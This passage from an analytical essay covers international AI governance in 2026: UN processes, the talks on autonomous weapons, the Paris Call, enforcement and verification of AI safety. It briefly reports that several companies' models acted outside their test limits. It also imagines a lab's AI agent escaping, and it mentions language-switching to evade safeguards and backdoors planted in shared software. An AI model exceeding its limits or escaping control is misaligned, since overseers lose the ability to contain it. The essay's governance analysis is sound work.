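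An open process can also find problems that a secret one would miss. A UN panel brief from November 2026 recommends that countries test AI systems in their own languages, because the models perform worse and can be less safe in many of them, including African languages and Caribbean creoles. An American intelligence agency has little reason to check whether a model's safeguards work in Yoruba, even though a user trying to get around them might switch to that language.

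### Scope, and the talks on autonomous weapons

The General Assembly restricted the panel and the Global Dialogue to non-military AI. This made them easier to create, but it excludes the uses that rivals fear most.

Weapons that choose and attack targets without human control come under a different UN process, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Its members began discussing these weapons after a 2013 decision. On 21 November 2026, after a week of talks in Geneva, they agreed to spend two years developing rules. The rules could be legally binding or optional, according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026). The convention's 128 parties could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban, according to *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026).

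About 100 countries wanted binding rules on autonomous weapons soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them (The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years*, 2026). The convention's members decide by consensus, so a few large arms producers can block the rest. One diplomat from a country that favours new laws called the outcome "disappointing" but said it could have been much worse. That seems about right, since the states most likely to build these weapons have given up nothing, but the talks now have a task and a date, which is more than they had before.

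The timing also shows how a security-led promise can take the place of a multilateral rule. On 20 November, the US treasury secretary said that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep people involved in military decisions. By the next morning, US opposition had helped keep a binding version of a similar idea off the agenda in Geneva. The US can hold both positions because the promise to Xi has no agreed definition and no inspectors, and either leader can drop it, whereas a treaty would take away some of that freedom.

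Frustrated governments could leave the consensus forum, as they did over landmines. When the same convention produced only weak limits on mines in 1996, Canada invited willing countries to negotiate a complete ban separately. They finished the Ottawa Treaty the following year, and more than 160 countries joined, though the United States, Russia and China never did. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave the treaty because they feared a Russian attack. A treaty on autonomous weapons without the main producers would probably face the same pressure sooner, since its members would be giving up a weapon that their likely enemies were still improving.

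### Enforcement

Security-led measures have the strongest penalties, but governments mostly aim them at other countries. Export controls can slow a rival, but they don't make anyone's models safer. The US government can prosecute an American company that breaks the chip export rules, yet it relies on a "morally binding" accord to get American AI developers to test their models.

The Paris Call has the opposite weakness. It deals directly with how companies develop AI, but compliance is voluntary, and Google and Meta did not sign. Developers that signed promised to build mechanisms that can shut down models within their control, including during training, and to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", wording that leaves a reluctant company plenty of room to do little. The French group CeSIA complained that the text lacks enforcement, and it sets no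 shared limits on risk, as Stanciuc (2026) notes in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*.

Membership of the Paris Call has grown since its launch. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names the first six governments and ten companies, and invites others to join. The Dutch government's list the next day included Japan, Sierra Leone and Britain. The Dutch text and Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) both include verification among the signatories' urgent needs, but the Canadian text leaves it out. None of the versions says who would do the verifying.

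Two weeks later, at a summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, Guterres asked governments to agree on a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with "independent, credible oversight" (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). He wants it to include these elements, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026):

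- shared safety measures, standards and approaches to testing
- basic transparency
- independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models
- help for countries that could not otherwise put the framework into practice.

The deadline looks unrealistic. Governments needed nearly a year to settle the terms of the scientific panel, which has no power over anyone. Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor will have to decide whether to keep pushing for a framework. One that only collected existing voluntary standards might be ready by November 2027. Independent oversight would need the consent of the United States, whose representative told the Security Council in September that dialogue must not become global governance.

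French President Emmanuel Macron argued that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call to get access to markets, a penalty that doesn't depend on American consent. In a video message to the Bridgetown summit, he said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the call. The EU already works this way, since the AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover for developers of general-purpose models. Losing customers in France and Japan would matter to a company such as Google, even if a declaration might not.

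Restricting market access would not control military AI or a model that anyone can download, and it invites retaliation. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs and restrictions on chip exports against countries whose digital rules he thought discriminated against American companies. Only governments that can withstand retaliation can therefore use market access to enforce rules, which in practice means a large group acting together.

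### What other countries stand to lose, and to offer

The UN panel reports that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China has 15%, which leaves 10% for all other countries. Most governments will therefore depend on one or both powers for advanced AI, and they have good reason not to depend on only one.

A country that picks a side can lose investment and suppliers from the other. G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, promised to phase out its large stock of Chinese equipment after American officials objected, and in April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it. The choice benefited G42 but also made its plans depend on American export licences. Under the chip rule of November 2026, data centres elsewhere also need US permission to keep serving some Chinese customers.

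Choosing sides also weakens a government's ability to make demands of AI companies. At the Bridgetown summit, an interviewer asked Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, whether an AI company should pay if its agent hacked a Barbadian bank, and whether her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off the company's models in an emergency. She said yes to both, and wanted the switch to be "a condition of the sale". Barbados has fewer than 300,000 people, so a company could refuse and lose little revenue. If the 18 governments behind the Paris Call put the same clause in their contracts, refusing would be expensive. A country that had pledged loyalty to one power would find it harder to join such a group against that power's companies.

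Countries other than the two leading powers can also act as brokers. Turobov, Coyle and Harding write in *Moving beyond competition* that the best "honest brokers" combine technical skill, balanced rules and good diplomatic connections. Singapore is a plausible example. It supplied some of the software for the institutes' joint test, and in 2025 it hosted researchers from American, Chinese and other institutions who agreed on priorities for AI safety research.

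Turobov and colleagues recommend that governments start by cooperating in fields where the benefits are obvious, namely farming, education, health, the environment and cybersecurity. They base this on 714 documents from the UN, NATO, the World Trade Organization and the OECD, which they analysed partly with ChatGPT, and conclude that the four organisations' approaches complement each other. I have reservations about this evidence.

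The documents, which end in March 2024, show what the organisations wrote, and officials draft such texts so that members can agree to them. The UN documents call weapons that kill without human involvement "morally repugnant" and say that international law should prohibit them, yet many of the same UN members left the 2026 weapons talks in Geneva without a mandate for a ban. The five fields are still sensible places to begin, although cybersecurity is at least as contentious as those talks.

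Nuclear testing offers a better precedent for brokers. Sweden couldn't make the superpowers agree to a test ban, but it could make sure that a detection method was ready when they did. In 1976, a disarmament conference accepted a Swedish proposal to set up a group of scientists to work out how countries could detect underground explosions by sharing earthquake data. The group included experts from both Cold War blocs and ran worldwide trials long before the superpowers wanted a complete ban. Its work became the basis of the monitoring system for the 1996 test-ban treaty. The treaty has never taken effect, partly because the United States and China have not ratified it, but the system has detected all six of North Korea's declared tests.

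### Verification, and what rivals can safely share

Bucknall and colleagues ask which kinds of AI safety research rivals could do together without helping each other too much. The worry is reasonable, because safety work sometimes makes AI more powerful. Training on human feedback, for example, came partly from safety research and made chatbots much more useful. Their test for any proposal comes down to three questions:

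- Would it add to dangerous capability, either by advancing AI everywhere or by helping the rival catch up?
- Would it reveal sensitive information, about AI or about something else, such as a power grid?
- Would it give the rival an opportunity to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software?

Bucknall and colleagues apply these questions to four areas of work.

| Area | Dangerous capability | Sensitive information | Opportunity for harm |
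|---|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | Low if the method only confirms a claim | Inspectors may learn about chips or site security | A partner may plant a flaw that lets it fake compliance |
| Shared protocols | Low, because they record what everyone already knows | Low if they avoid security topics | No access to systems, but states may bend standards in their own favour |
| Shared infrastructure | Computing power and general software can serve any project | May expose details of national systems | Misuse and hidden backdoors |
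| Evaluations | Tricks that bring out a model's best performance can improve the rival's models | High for cyber or biological tests | Joint tests may need privileged access to models |

They judge the first two areas less risky. Verification poses less risk because confirming a claim reveals less than an open-ended investigation. An inspector checking whether a developer trained a model on a particular dataset needs only a yes or no, but asking what the model was trained on could reveal trade secrets. The Open Skies Treaty also limited what inspectors could learn. Its members could fly over each other's territory, but only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution, and the host could inspect the aircraft first or supply one of its own.

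Shared protocols do well because they are mostly based on existing practice. Companies made safety commitments at the Seoul summit in 2024, and 17 Chinese companies signed a separate set organised by a government-linked institute. Comparing the two sets would reveal almost nothing sensitive. A common incident-reporting form would be just as safe and more useful.

Governments can use the same three questions to sort the information in a single warning. If a Chinese laboratory's AI agent escaped, Beijing could tell Washington which files and network addresses to look for. That would help American engineers find the agent but teach them little about how to build one. Sharing the instructions that led the agent to break out would be riskier, because another laboratory could use them to attack someone.

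Working together also makes each side more willing to trust the result. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but they disagreed for years about how to measure an explosion. The Americans preferred a cable buried near the bomb, and the Soviets preferred seismometers. In the 1988 Joint Verification Experiment, scientists from each country measured a blast at the other's test site and compared the methods. The treaty took effect in 1990.

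The study is a limited guide to action because it ranks the areas by risk and deliberately leaves aside how much good each would do. A protocol may therefore score well because it requires so little. The study also assesses research into verification, which is easier than verification itself. A method for proving how much computing power a training run used may be harmless in a university but much less welcome in a data centre that also serves an army. The methods are also immature. Mathematical proofs of a system's behaviour can't yet handle large language models, and tamper-proof hardware checks were at an early stage when the study appeared.

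### Could governments combine the two?

Governments will probably use both approaches, so it matters how the parts affect each other.

In one possible arrangement, the United States and China would privately warn each other of urgent incidents, and all countries would use public standards to classify incidents and test models. Both powers would have incidents to report. According to the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety*, models from the American companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and the Chinese company Moonshot all acted outside the limits of their tests in 2026.

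The channel could weaken the standards if the two governments kept what they learned to themselves, because everyone else would write rules without the best evidence. The standards could also weaken the channel, because an official who expects a warning to become public will hesitate to send it. Aviation offers a partial solution. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential safety reports from American pilots and air traffic controllers, removed the names and published the lessons. It can do this because it doesn't regulate airlines and can't punish anyone. A neutral technical body could publish AI incidents the same way, after a delay of some months, but there are so few leading AI companies that readers would often guess which one was involved.

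**Secret testing with a public scientific panel.** Allies would study the worst dangers in secret, and the UN panel would inform everyone else. This arrangement fits each group's abilities, but the secret programmes could hire the best evaluators and classify their results, leaving the panel to summarise whatever remained. Requiring the programmes to publish at least the severity of each danger would help, and they could do so in the Paris Call's standard format. But a very detailed public report could show an attacker what to try.

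The signatories of the Paris Call could first put its promises into practice, then offer them to the UN as a draft of Guterres's framework. The Paris Call already covers much of his list, including common testing and independent evaluation. The largest gap is practical help for poorer countries, for which participants at Bridgetown proposed shared regional pools of AI chips. If the coalition brings a finished text, countries that had no part in writing it may reject it for that reason alone. UN negotiations could also give companies that dislike the Paris Call an excuse to wait for global rules.

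**Open research with a private agreement.** Scientists from both powers and a host such as Singapore would develop verification methods in public, and the two governments would negotiate separately over whether to use them. Bucknall and colleagues suggest publishing the code and paying outsiders to find flaws, which would make a backdoor harder to hide. This design has the best historical support of the four, from the Swedish proposal and the 1988 experiment. The governments also concede the least under it, because neither has to accept an inspection until it has seen the method work.

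American chip controls are the most immediate obstacle to developing a shared method for checking AI hardware. The method has to run on real chips, and Chinese researchers can't legally buy the newest American ones. A third country hosting the work could begin with older chips that the United States and China both already use, but a method that works only on those would be out of date by the time the two governments signed an agreement. The United States would eventually have to let Chinese scientists examine some of its restricted chips under supervision in the host country, and China would have to allow the same for its own chips.
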